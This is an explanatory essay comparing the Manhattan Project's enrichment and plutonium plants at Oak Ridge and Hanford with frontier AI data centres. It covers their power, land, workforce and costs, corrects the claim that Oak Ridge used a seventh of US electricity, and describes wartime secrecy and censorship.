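# The Manhattan Project, the Soviet atomic programme and frontier AI: how visible is a giant secret project?

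## What does a bomb programme have to build, and what does an AI programme?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs. It formally began under the US Army in August 1942, and its bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three years later. The Soviet Union ran its own programme and tested its first bomb in 1949. Both governments built some of the largest industrial plants of their time to make these weapons, and both tried to keep the plants secret.

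A frontier AI programme is the people, chips, data centres and money an organisation uses to develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run well-known examples. People often compare such programmes to the Manhattan Project, usually because of their cost or possible military importance. The comparison also raises the question of how much outsiders can see of a giant technical project, which depends on what the project has to build.

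### Why a bomb needs a factory

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron (an uncharged particle) strikes a suitable nucleus, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough suitable material is packed together to form what is called a critical mass, the reaction sustains itself. In a bomb, it multiplies fast enough to cause an explosion.

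Very few materials can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Weapons use two of these fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985) puts the minimum for a practical weapon at 20 per cent, and American weapon-grade uranium at above 90 per cent. Plutonium-239 barely exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor can make it from uranium-238. Hydrogen bombs also need fissile material, because a fission explosion has to ignite the hydrogen.

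Getting fissile material is harder than designing a bomb that uses it. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, in *Fissile materials*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, call access to it the main technical barrier between a state and nuclear weapons. Spending on the Manhattan Project is consistent with this. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, finds that about 80 per cent of the money went on the plants for making fissile material and 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He interprets the project as industrial production more than scientific research.

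Spending is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since a few hundred physicists cost less than a factory however hard their problem is. Wellerstein also argues from the German programme, writing that German scientists were not far behind in their understanding but that Germany never came close to turning it into an industry. The case is suggestive but not conclusive, because the German government also failed to settle on a coherent strategy, as Gosling (2010) notes in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history.

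The step from laboratory to factory was also a gamble for the Americans. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 public account of the project, the physicist Henry Smyth called the proposed jump in scale "staggering". He thought that in peacetime no sane engineer would have attempted it in a single stage.

### From ore to a uranium bomb

The uranium route starts at a mine. A mill extracts uranium oxide from the ore, and for most enrichment methods a chemical plant then converts the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at 56.5 degrees Celsius. Enrichment, the next step, is the difficult one because the two isotopes are chemically identical and ordinary chemical processes can't separate them. Engineers must rely on a difference of three neutrons per atom, a little over one per cent of the weight.

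The Army built its enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, put three methods into production there, and his advisers had considered a fourth:

- **Electromagnetic separation.** Operators give uranium atoms an electric charge and send them through a magnetic field in a vacuum. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes arrive at different collectors. The yield of a single machine is tiny: by Gosling's account, one laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram of uranium-235.
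- **Gaseous diffusion.** Pumps force uranium hexafluoride through a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly more readily, so the gas on the far side is very slightly richer. The plant repeats the step through a long chain of barriers, known as a cascade.
- **Liquid thermal diffusion.** Liquid hexafluoride fills the narrow gap between two upright pipes, one inside the other. Steam heats the inner pipe and water cools the outer one. The lighter molecules tend to gather by the hot wall, and convection carries them to the top.
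- **The gas centrifuge.** A cylinder spins the gas at high speed, which drives the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the lighter ones nearer the axis. American engineers at first thought this the best hope, but their machines shook violently at certain speeds, leaked and wore out their bearings. As the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* recounts, Groves decided in January 1944 that the work did not justify further expansion.

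A diffusion plant has to be so large because each step enriches the uranium only slightly. Lighter hexafluoride molecules move about 0.4 per cent faster than heavier ones, so a perfect barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 1.0043. That ratio is roughly 0.0072 in natural uranium and 9 in 90 per cent enriched uranium, some 1,240 times higher. Reaching 90 per cent therefore takes ln(1,240) / ln(1.0043), or about 1,660, perfect steps. Real barriers are less effective, and the Department of Energy's *Gaseous Diffusion* refers to thousands of stages.

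Most of the gas also passes through the stages many times, because each stage sends part of its gas back down the cascade. The Smyth Report's chapter *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, estimates that the first stage may have to handle 100,000 times the volume of gas that leaves the top. All of that pumping takes electricity, and centrifuges do the same separative work, the standard measure of enrichment, with a small fraction of the power. Once later engineers had made centrifuges reliable, states had a much less conspicuous way to enrich uranium.

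None of this machinery was proven when construction began. Workers started on the diffusion plant in June 1943, before anyone had found a suitable barrier. The barrier's holes had to be about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, and its material had to withstand pressure and a highly corrosive gas. Groves hedged by building three kinds of plant at once. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, the war's only uranium bomb required the combined output of all three.

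The uranium bomb was comparatively simple. An explosive charge fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, and together they exceeded the critical mass. Physicists had been discussing this gun design since 1940, and *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) treats the supply of enriched uranium as its principal challenge. Only about 64 kilograms were available, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), so no uranium bomb was exploded as a test before the one dropped on Hiroshima.

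### From ore to a plutonium bomb

The plutonium route avoids isotope separation. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two chemically. In 1941 this looked like the cheaper and simpler way to a bomb. But a programme first has to make the plutonium, atom by atom, in a nuclear reactor.

A reactor is an arrangement of uranium in which fission continues at a steady, controlled rate. The wartime reactors used natural uranium surrounded by graphite blocks, which slowed the neutrons and made them more likely to split uranium-235. Some neutrons strike uranium-238 instead. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* describes how uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Each decay changes one element into another by converting a neutron in the nucleus into a proton.

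Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor, an experimental pile of graphite and uranium, at the University of Chicago in December 1942. It operated at about half a watt. The chemical company DuPont then built a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and later the production reactors at Hanford, Washington, beside the Columbia River. Fission produces a great deal of heat, and the Hanford reactors needed a constant flow of cold river water to carry it away.

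The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* describes the production cycle. Workers sealed short uranium rods, called slugs, in aluminium and loaded them into tubes running through the reactor's graphite. Every four to six weeks they pushed some of the slugs out of the back of the reactor into a pool of water. The slugs were intensely radioactive and stayed under water for two or three months while the worst of the heat and radiation died down. Trains then carried them in shielded casks to a separation plant, where operators dissolved them and extracted the plutonium in more than a dozen chemical steps, a process now called reprocessing. Each kilogram of plutonium required about 4,000 kilograms of uranium.

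The plutonium route avoids the difficulty of isotope separation, but the radiation it produces offsets part of this advantage. The plants that separated plutonium from the fuel needed heavy shielding, and their waste went into underground tanks that still cause problems at the site. Dissolving the fuel also releases trapped gases, including radioactive krypton-85, which accumulates in the atmosphere because it does not react chemically.

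Hanford's first delivery of plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945. Designing a plutonium bomb was much harder than designing a uranium one. As late as 1943 scientists could only guess at many of plutonium's properties, and the gun design proved too slow for it because stray neutrons from the plutonium would have started the reaction before the pieces had fully come together. Los Alamos switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Nobody could be sure that it would work, so the scientists tested it in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, before the Army used a second such bomb on Nagasaki. Weapon design was a serious problem in its own right, although it occupied a laboratory and not an industrial region.

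### From chips to an AI model

An AI programme starts with chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform a very large number of simple calculations at once. AI developers generally buy or rent these chips, which a separate industry designs and manufactures. Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

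The chips go into a data centre, a group of buildings full of computers. The chips have to exchange data quickly, so engineers pack them close together in cabinets called racks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs. It is a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data centre. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Air cannot remove the heat fast enough, so liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries it to large cooling machines outdoors. The electricity comes from the public grid, from power stations on the site, or from both.

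Developers use this equipment for training runs, the computations that turn data into an AI model. A language model begins as a very large set of arbitrary numbers. The training software feeds it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further, for example on human ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

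Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took around 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. A 2024 tablet computer would have needed about 400,000 years to do them.

A training run produces the adjusted numbers, called the model weights, which are stored as a computer file. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. The developer loads the weights onto many machines to answer customers' requests. This also takes computation, often in the same kind of building as the training. A data centre can therefore train a model one month and serve customers the next with little visible change, whereas a reactor or a diffusion plant has a narrower range of uses.

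A data centre can be far from its customers because distance adds little delay. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, according to Epoch AI, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. The developer can therefore build wherever there is enough electricity, much as DuPont had to put its reactors where there was enough cold water.

### What there is to hide, and how to measure it

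A programme of either kind can have three secrets: that it exists, where its plants are, and what it has achieved. The last covers how much plutonium a bomb programme has made and whether its bomb works, or what an AI programme's newest model can do.

A secret project's sites, purpose and results can each leak without the others. People living around Oak Ridge could hardly miss the construction, but they did not know its purpose, and neither did most of the workforce. In his announcement of 6 August 1945, which Teaching American History publishes as *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, President Truman said the workers saw great quantities of material going in but "they see nothing coming out of these plants", because the explosive charge is so small. A bomb test proves that a country has succeeded without revealing where its factories are. Similarly, a company that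 releases a model shows what it can do without revealing which data centre trained it.

An Epoch AI guide describes the Manhattan Project as a somewhat inapt comparison for AI because a large data centre is so hard to hide, citing the cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. This evidence helps outsiders locate a data centre, but Epoch AI acknowledges in the same guide that they often do not know for certain who is using the computers inside.

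Outsiders usually first notice a programme's industrial footprint, the power, land, labour, materials and money it visibly uses. They may also detect a signature, a physical trace such as heat, gas or a power line from which they can infer the activity behind it. Four measures of the footprint apply to both bomb plants and data centres, but each needs some care.

Power is the most direct of these measures for a diffusion plant or a data centre, since both use electricity to make their product. For data centres, it is important to separate IT power, which runs the computing equipment, from total power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Electricity use is a much weaker measure of a plutonium reactor, whose most obvious trace is the heat it gives off. Land is easy to measure from a map or a photograph, but a fence can enclose far more ground than the buildings cover. The workforce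 changes over a project's life, and comparing one site's builders with another's operators would be worthless, so it is good practice to count the two groups separately, as Truman's statement did.

Money is the hardest to compare. Construction costs need to be separated from running costs, and construction accounted for nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending. Sums from the 1940s also need converting into modern prices, and the result depends on the index used. Wellerstein chose an index of labour costs because most of the work was construction; an index of consumer prices would give a different total.

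## How big were Oak Ridge and Hanford?

Most of the Manhattan Project's money and workers went to Oak Ridge and Hanford. The Oak Ridge site appears in wartime documents as the Clinton Engineer Works, and its staff knew the plants by code names: Y-12 for the electromagnetic plant, K-25 for gaseous diffusion, S-50 for thermal diffusion and X-10 for the pilot reactor and its laboratories. The Hanford Engineer Works had three production reactors, B, D and F, and the chemical plants that extracted their plutonium.

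### Did Oak Ridge use a seventh of America's electricity?

The widely repeated claim that the completed Oak Ridge site consumed about one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States is wrong. It appears in the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that carried out the project. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Cameron Reed checked the figure against wartime records because he thought it improbable for a single site when war industries across the country were running at full capacity.

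Oak Ridge's highest sustained electricity consumption came in August 1945, when it used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average draw of about 269 megawatts (200 million kilowatt-hours / 744 hours). American power stations generated about 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year between 1943 and 1945, or roughly 22.7 billion a month. Oak Ridge's share was therefore about 0.9 per cent (200 million / 22.7 billion). Nichols's figure was too high by a factor of 16.

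The Army's own records support Reed's starting point. In its history of the site, the Manhattan District (1946) recorded the 200 million kilowatt-hours and a peak demand of 298 megawatts that August. The site's average demand of 269 megawatts was about 90 per cent of that peak, as one would expect of plants that ran day and night. The summary at the front of the same volume gives 300 million kilowatt-hours for the month, which can't be right because it would require an average of 403 megawatts, far above the recorded peak.

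Oak Ridge bought its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that ran dams and power stations across the region. Reed suspects that Nichols's number was meant to be Oak Ridge's share of TVA's power, and that Nichols mistakenly gave it as a share of the nation's. TVA's generating capacity grew from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942 to 2,507 megawatts in August 1945. Oak Ridge's transmission equipment could deliver up to 310 megawatts, about 12 per cent of the later figure.

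This explanation is plausible but unproven, and 12 per cent is closer to one-eighth than to one-seventh. The original claim is wrong whether or not Reed has found its source, because one-seventh of national generation would have been a constant draw of about 4,400 megawatts, more than all of TVA's generators combined could supply. The Manhattan District ranked Oak Ridge as TVA's second-largest customer.

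Reed presented the same correction to fellow physicists under the title *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error*, and the error has persisted. Several editions of Gosling's official history repeat the claim, citing Nichols. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, a page about a roadside exhibit last updated in December 2024, repeats it too. Its version is less accurate than the original because it applies the one-seventh figure to the whole period from 1943 to 1945, and the plants were unfinished for most of that time.

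### Where Oak Ridge's power went

Even so, 0.9 per cent of a country's electricity is a great deal for one site. The Manhattan District built in Tennessee mainly for the power, giving an abundant and continuous supply more weight than any other requirement. Its engineers planned the 310 megawatts around the following loads, which they expected the site to reach in December 1945.

| Part of the site | Expected load (megawatts) |
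|---|---|
| Electromagnetic plant (Y-12) | 200 |
| Gaseous diffusion plant (K-25) | 80 |
| Town of Oak Ridge | 23 |
| Thermal diffusion plant (S-50) | 6 |
| Pilot reactor and laboratories (X-10) | 1 |

The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, was the main consumer of electricity during the war. Reed found that it used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and the end of July 1945, about 100 times the energy that the Hiroshima bomb released.

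The 6 megawatts of electricity for S-50 leave out most of the energy the plant used, because thermal diffusion ran on heat. The plant took its steam from the boilers of the K-25 powerhouse next door. The Manhattan District expected this demand for steam to reduce the electricity the powerhouse could generate, and TVA built another line into the area to make up for it.

The K-25 powerhouse was a large project in itself. According to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*, it had three coal-fired boilers and 14 turbine generators with a combined rating of 238 megawatts, compared with 132 megawatts for TVA's nearby Norris Dam. Its coal yard could hold 250,000 tons. Construction began in June 1943, before K-25's designers knew how fast the plant's compressors would have to turn. A compressor's speed depends on the frequency of its electricity supply, and the public grid supplied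 only 60 cycles a second. The engineers therefore built a power station that could produce a range of frequencies and settled the speed later. In the end, nearly all of K-25 could run at 60 cycles.

The 238 megawatts is the capacity of the powerhouse's generators. K-25 was expected to need only a third of that in 1945, and the powerhouse could pass its surplus to TVA. The site's 269 megawatts already covers electricity from every source, so adding the 238 to it would be a mistake.

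In April 1945, the planners forecast that the site would need 455 megawatts in January 1946. They were extending both the electromagnetic and the diffusion plants, and they ordered new power lines and substations to meet the demand. The war ended before the site needed that much.

### Hanford's river water

Hanford used much less electricity than Oak Ridge. The Manhattan District (1946) gave the connected load of Hanford's three reactor areas as 84.85 megawatts in its volume on the plant's operation. Connected load is the combined rating of the equipment wired to the supply, so the average draw would have been lower. Water-pump motors accounted for more than 60 megawatts of the connected load. The figure excludes the separation plants and the workers' town.

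Each reactor was rated at 250 megawatts. The wartime reactors generated no electricity, so the water had to carry all of this away as heat. Together the three could release 750 megawatts into the Columbia River, almost nine times the electrical load of the areas around them.

About 30,000 gallons of water a minute flowed through each reactor, or 90,000 gallons (340,000 litres) a minute for all three. The Manhattan District compared this with the needs of a city of a million people. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Exploring the Reactor* gives a slightly lower figure of 27,000 gallons a minute for B Reactor and adds that the water spent only about a second inside. At either rate, a reactor at full power would have warmed the water by a little over 30 degrees Celsius. Operators then held the water in a basin while its short-lived radioactivity decayed, and returned it to the river.

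Published figures for Hanford's water use vary widely because they measure different things. The Manhattan District's design volume (1946) estimated that each reactor area would need 60,000 to 80,000 gallons a minute, of which only 30,000 would cool the reactor. The rest was for refrigeration machinery, boilers, steam turbine condensers and other uses. The 40 pumps on the riverbank had a combined rating of about 366,000 gallons a minute, four times the flow through the reactors.

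Much of this extra capacity was for emergencies. Control rods could stop the chain reaction in about two and a half seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel would keep producing heat, at first about a fifth of the normal amount. The engineers feared that if the water failed, a steam explosion could scatter radioactive uranium and force them to abandon the area. So they gave each reactor electric pumps, steam-driven pumps that did not depend on the grid, and elevated tanks that would empty through the reactor if both kinds of pump stopped.

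### Land, and the people who lived on it

The same fear of an accident determined how much land Hanford took. The designers wanted a manufacturing area of about 12 by 16 miles, with no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of it and no public highway or railway within 10. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council puts the land acquired at 670 square miles (about 1,700 square kilometres).

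Very little of the Hanford site was built on. Each reactor area covered roughly 700 acres, so the three together occupied about half of one per cent of the site. But one of the chemical separation buildings was 800 feet long, 65 feet wide and 80 feet high, according to a caption published by the Department of Energy (2013).

The Oak Ridge reservation was about a seventh the size of Hanford, at 93 square miles or nearly 60,000 acres. The Army had at first looked for at least 200 square miles because it hoped to put all the main production plants in one place, but it later moved the plutonium reactors to Washington State. Despite its smaller size, Oak Ridge had far more people and used far more electricity than Hanford. Hanford was larger mostly because the planners wanted to keep its reactors far from their neighbours.

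People were living on both sites when the Army arrived. Hanford was a small farming community on a bend of the Columbia River. At Oak Ridge, the government bought the farms outright because it considered ownership necessary for security. Families were still leaving when construction started, and an electricity contract of February 1943 required TVA to keep supplying, metering and billing residents who had not yet moved out. Three of the new town's 12 schools started in buildings that were already on the land.

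### Builders and operators

The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce is about 125,000. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, traced it to a formerly secret personnel report, which shows contractor employment peaking at 125,310 in June 1944. In late 1942 the project had barely existed outside offices and laboratories.

That is a count for a single month. The same report has a graph of everyone the contractors hired up to the end of 1946, and Wellerstein reads the total as about 610,000. More than 560,000 of those jobs had ended by then. Some ended because the building work was complete, but workers also quit or lost their jobs throughout the war.

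Turnover among construction workers averaged 17 per cent a month at Oak Ridge and 20 per cent at Hanford. At 20 per cent, a contractor has to hire the equivalent of his entire crew every five months to keep it the same size. Three Hanford builders resigned for every one managers dismissed. Of those who resigned, 26 per cent gave illness as the reason, 13 per cent gave poor working conditions, and only 2 per cent complained about pay. Turnover among operators in the Oak Ridge plants was lower, at 6.6 per cent a month.

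Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war, and rounds this to half a million, or one American in 250. He assumes that contractors replaced about 17 per cent of the whole workforce every month, a rate he chose because it reproduces the total number of hires. He also counts anyone who left and came back as two people, so the true number may be lower.

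Los Alamos, the laboratory people most associate with the bomb, hardly shows on the employment graph. Wellerstein puts it at a couple of thousand people at most, under 2 per cent of the peak. Hanford's contractors would lose more workers than that in a month at the height of construction, when a fifth of their builders left each month, or several thousand people.

The National Park Service's *About Hanford* reports that the Army and DuPont recruited nearly 100,000 people for Hanford between 1943 and 1945. About 50,000 lived in the construction camp at its peak, a number the Department of Energy also gives. The Army demolished the camp after the builders left. The plant's operators lived in Richland, a separate town that DuPont ran under the Army's supervision.

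Oak Ridge was first planned as a town of 13,000 people, but the planners raised this to 42,000 and then to 66,000. The population reached about 75,000 in the summer of 1945, which made Oak Ridge the fifth-largest city in Tennessee. Employment had peaked at 82,000 that May, and many workers commuted. At one time almost 25,000 vehicles entered and left each day, and about 50 contract bus routes brought people from as far as 90 miles away. The government built or improved about 300 miles of roads and streets inside the reservation.

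### What it cost, month by month

The Army's programme had cost $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. Annual spending rose from $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, two months after employment had peaked. The monthly accounts come from Hewlett and Anderson's official history *The New World*, in a table that Stan Norris posted beneath Wellerstein's article.

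Monthly spending to the end of August 1945 adds up to about $1.75 billion. The $2.2 billion that people quote as the price of the first bombs also includes the 16 months after Japan's surrender, which account for a fifth of the total. Wellerstein puts total American war spending at about $300 billion, so either sum is less than 1 per cent of it.

Oak Ridge received roughly 60 per cent of the project's funding, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. That comes to about $1.3 billion. The Manhattan District spent $107 million of it on the town and its services, including more than $57 million on housing. The $107 million was around 5 per cent of the whole project's cost, comparable with the 4 per cent that Wellerstein attributes to Los Alamos.

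Oak Ridge used 4.6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity between October 1943 and December 1946, at a surprisingly low cost of $18.3 million, or 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site's power demand was conspicuous enough to start a national legend, but the bill was less than 1 per cent of the project's spending, so an outsider could have learned almost nothing about that demand from a budget.

### Diffusion after the war

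Gaseous diffusion proved the most productive and economical of the wartime enrichment methods, and the government soon gave up the others. It shut S-50 in September 1945, and Reed's graph shows Y-12's electricity use falling sharply at the end of the war. By December 1946 employment at Oak Ridge had fallen 65 per cent, from 82,000 to 28,737. Power consumption had fallen only 21 per cent, to 157 million kilowatt-hours that month, an average of 212 megawatts, presumably because the diffusion plants needed fewer people for each megawatt. Counting the cars at the gates would therefore have suggested a much steeper decline than measuring the site's power use.

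The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over from the Army in January 1947. During the 1950s it expanded enrichment far beyond the wartime scale, adding diffusion plants at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio to the one at Oak Ridge. Two of the diffusion plants drew more power than TVA and the Hoover, Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams could have supplied together, according to a passage from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb reproduced in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. By 1957 the Commission was using 6.7 per cent of the country's electricity.

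Rhodes's percentage covers all of the Commission's sites, and he gives no figure in megawatts, but a minimum can be worked out. National generation averaged about 31 gigawatts in the war years, and 6.7 per cent of that is 2.1 gigawatts. The Commission's real consumption was higher, because the country was generating considerably more by 1957. The comparison with the dams suggests a similarly large figure for the two diffusion plants alone, since TVA already had 2.5 gigawatts of capacity in 1945. On that basis, the two plants drew at least nine times as much power as all of Oak Ridge had in August 1945.

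The building programme also used more than 11 per cent of a year's American nickel production and about a third of the country's stainless steel and hydrofluoric acid. The Commission's capital investment grew from $1.4 billion in 1947 to almost $9 billion in 1955. According to Rhodes, this was more than the combined investment of General Motors, Bethlehem Steel, US Steel, Alcoa, DuPont and Goodyear. Nichols's figure of one-seventh was wrong for the wartime project, but a decade later the American nuclear weapons complex was using about half that share.

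## How did the Army hide the plants, and from whom?

The Army could not make Oak Ridge or Hanford invisible. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the Army's security officers thought total secrecy unlikely in so large a programme and concentrated on protecting its scientific ideas, industrial methods and military purpose.

The Army hid the plants mainly from Germany. If German leaders learned that the United States was serious about a bomb, they might speed up their own work or send spies and saboteurs, and the Allies would lose the advantage of surprise. Project leaders assumed that the Soviet Union, then an ally, would also find out sooner or later. The Army also kept the plants' purpose from many people at home, including most of Congress and most of its own workforce.

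### Remote sites and plain names

Remote sites helped hide the plants, although the Army also considered electric power and safety when it chose Oak Ridge and Hanford. Isolation helped secrecy most at Los Alamos, 35 miles from Santa Fe. The Army ran that site directly and had few neighbours to placate, so its security officers tried to keep every mention of it out of the newspapers.

The official names revealed little. Clinton was a small town near Oak Ridge, and a "Clinton Engineer Works" could have made almost anything. "Manhattan Engineer District" sounded like one of the Army engineers' ordinary regional offices. Security officers added code names for use in documents. Los Alamos became Site Y, and the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago, became A. H. Comas. Plutonium became 94, which disguised it poorly because 94 is its atomic number.

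### Compartmentalisation

Groves called compartmentalisation, the practice of giving each worker only the information the job required, "the very heart of security". Managers divided employees into small groups and forbade them to inspect or discuss one another's work. Badge colours showed how much a person was allowed to know. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges, and the senior scientists who knew that the goal was a bomb wore white ones.

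The Army treated its suppliers in the same way. It split up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody could learn much from one set. It told manufacturers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several firms, because a single supplier might have worked out a plant's purpose from its orders.

Most of these measures were denial, which means keeping an adversary from seeing something. At Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, officials also used deception, giving the workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product.

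Military projects had used compartmentalisation before, but *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) argues that the Manhattan Project did so on an unusual scale, because tens of thousands of people worked directly on a product they could not identify. Wellerstein doubts this has happened often since. Even in American nuclear plants during the Cold War, workers who handled plutonium knew what it was.

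Many scientists thought the policy did serious harm. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first pressed for an American bomb programme, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the work by eighteen months. He thought nobody had realised early enough that a plant could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the people who each knew half of the argument could not talk to each other. This is hard to verify. If he was right, much of the delay probably came before Groves took over, since the civilian committees that ran the early research already had strict rules of their own.

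Groves thought the policy made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs, but he relaxed it where the work required it. In June 1943 he agreed with Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, on a list of what information their two laboratories could exchange and who could exchange it. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or one of his chosen group leaders had to travel to Chicago.

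### Background checks and censored mail

The Army investigated its employees' backgrounds, but it needed scientists badly enough to accept some risks, even with Oppenheimer, who knew more about the bomb than almost anyone. Groves appointed him knowing that he had given money to Communist-supported causes and that his wife and brother had been Communists. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later explained that finishing the bomb quickly came before everything else, including security clearances.

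The project also had its own counterintelligence force, with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. Its agents followed suspects and installed listening devices, sometimes posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers.

Censors at Los Alamos began reading everyone's letters in December 1943. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018) lists the forbidden subjects, which included the names and professions of colleagues, the number of people on the site, and any detail of its location beyond New Mexico. Residents handed in their letters unsealed and received mail at numbered post office boxes instead of street addresses. The physicist Richard Feynman and his wife wrote to each other in code for fun, until the censors insisted that she enclose a key. Oak Ridge and Hanford also had some mail censorship, but less evidence of it survives.

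### Money that few in Congress understood

At first the Army paid for the project from a general engineering budget, which was possible while the sums were modest. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, so they could no longer avoid telling someone in Congress.

On 18 February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff and Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science administrator, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators in June. Those seven of the 531 members of Congress agreed to get the money through without public discussion of its purpose.

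Most members accepted their leaders' word, but Albert Engel of Michigan did not. Officials had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge in late 1943. In February 1945 he told the War Department that he had heard rumours of extravagance and waste and wanted to see the sites before approving more funds. Stimson persuaded him not to object in public. That May, Engel and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back satisfied. Engel could ask awkward questions without knowing any physics because the project's spending had attracted rumours.

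### The request to editors

The Office of Censorship was a civilian agency under Byron Price, a former Associated Press executive. The law allowed it to open international mail, but American newspapers and radio stations followed its published code voluntarily. In February 1943, Bush proposed extending the code to atomic energy. Groves resisted at first, because a list of banned subjects would show the press what interested the government. Price's deputy Nathaniel Howard, a former Cleveland newspaper editor, convinced Groves that nothing else would work.

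Price sent his request on 28 June 1943. It went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). He asked editors not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission, or the military use of radioactive materials, heavy water or cyclotrons (machines that accelerate charged particles). He also listed elements to avoid, including uranium, thorium and ytterbium.

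Some of these words were decoys, included to camouflage the list's real purpose, as Groves explained in his memoir (passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, 2025). He gave yttrium as his example, but the published versions of the list have ytterbium, so he probably misremembered. The versions also differ from one another. *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972), a thesis on the Office of Censorship, has polonium where the National Counterintelligence Center has plutonium. Polonium is more likely, because the Army is unlikely to have sent thousands of editors the name of an element that it was disguising in its own documents.

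Even with decoys, the request revealed to many people that the government cared about uranium. McDaniel thinks thousands of them could have accurately guessed the project's importance just from reading such warnings. The censors still applied the ban widely, and even had the publishers of *Superman* rearrange a story in which the hero withstood a bombardment from a cyclotron.

Groves made an exception for newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford because local people already knew about the sites, and he thought a sudden silence would make them more curious. The Knoxville papers could print social notes about Oak Ridge employees as long as the items did not help a reader work out what the plants were for. At Hanford, the Army had displaced about 1,200 residents, and some of the land purchases had ended up in court. Local papers could report these disputes if they left out the purpose of the site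 and its links with other parts of the project. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran Hanford for the Army, promised the editors that he would give them the news when it broke, and he did so on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

Journalists mostly cooperated. According to the publisher's summary of *Secrets of Victory* (Sweeney, 2001), no print journalist and only one radio journalist deliberately broke the censorship code during the war after learning of it and understanding its intent. The Army still had its own staff check about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines.

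### What leaked anyway

The Army's historians counted more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. These totals became public in 2014, when the Department of Energy released the last volumes of the project's official history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*.

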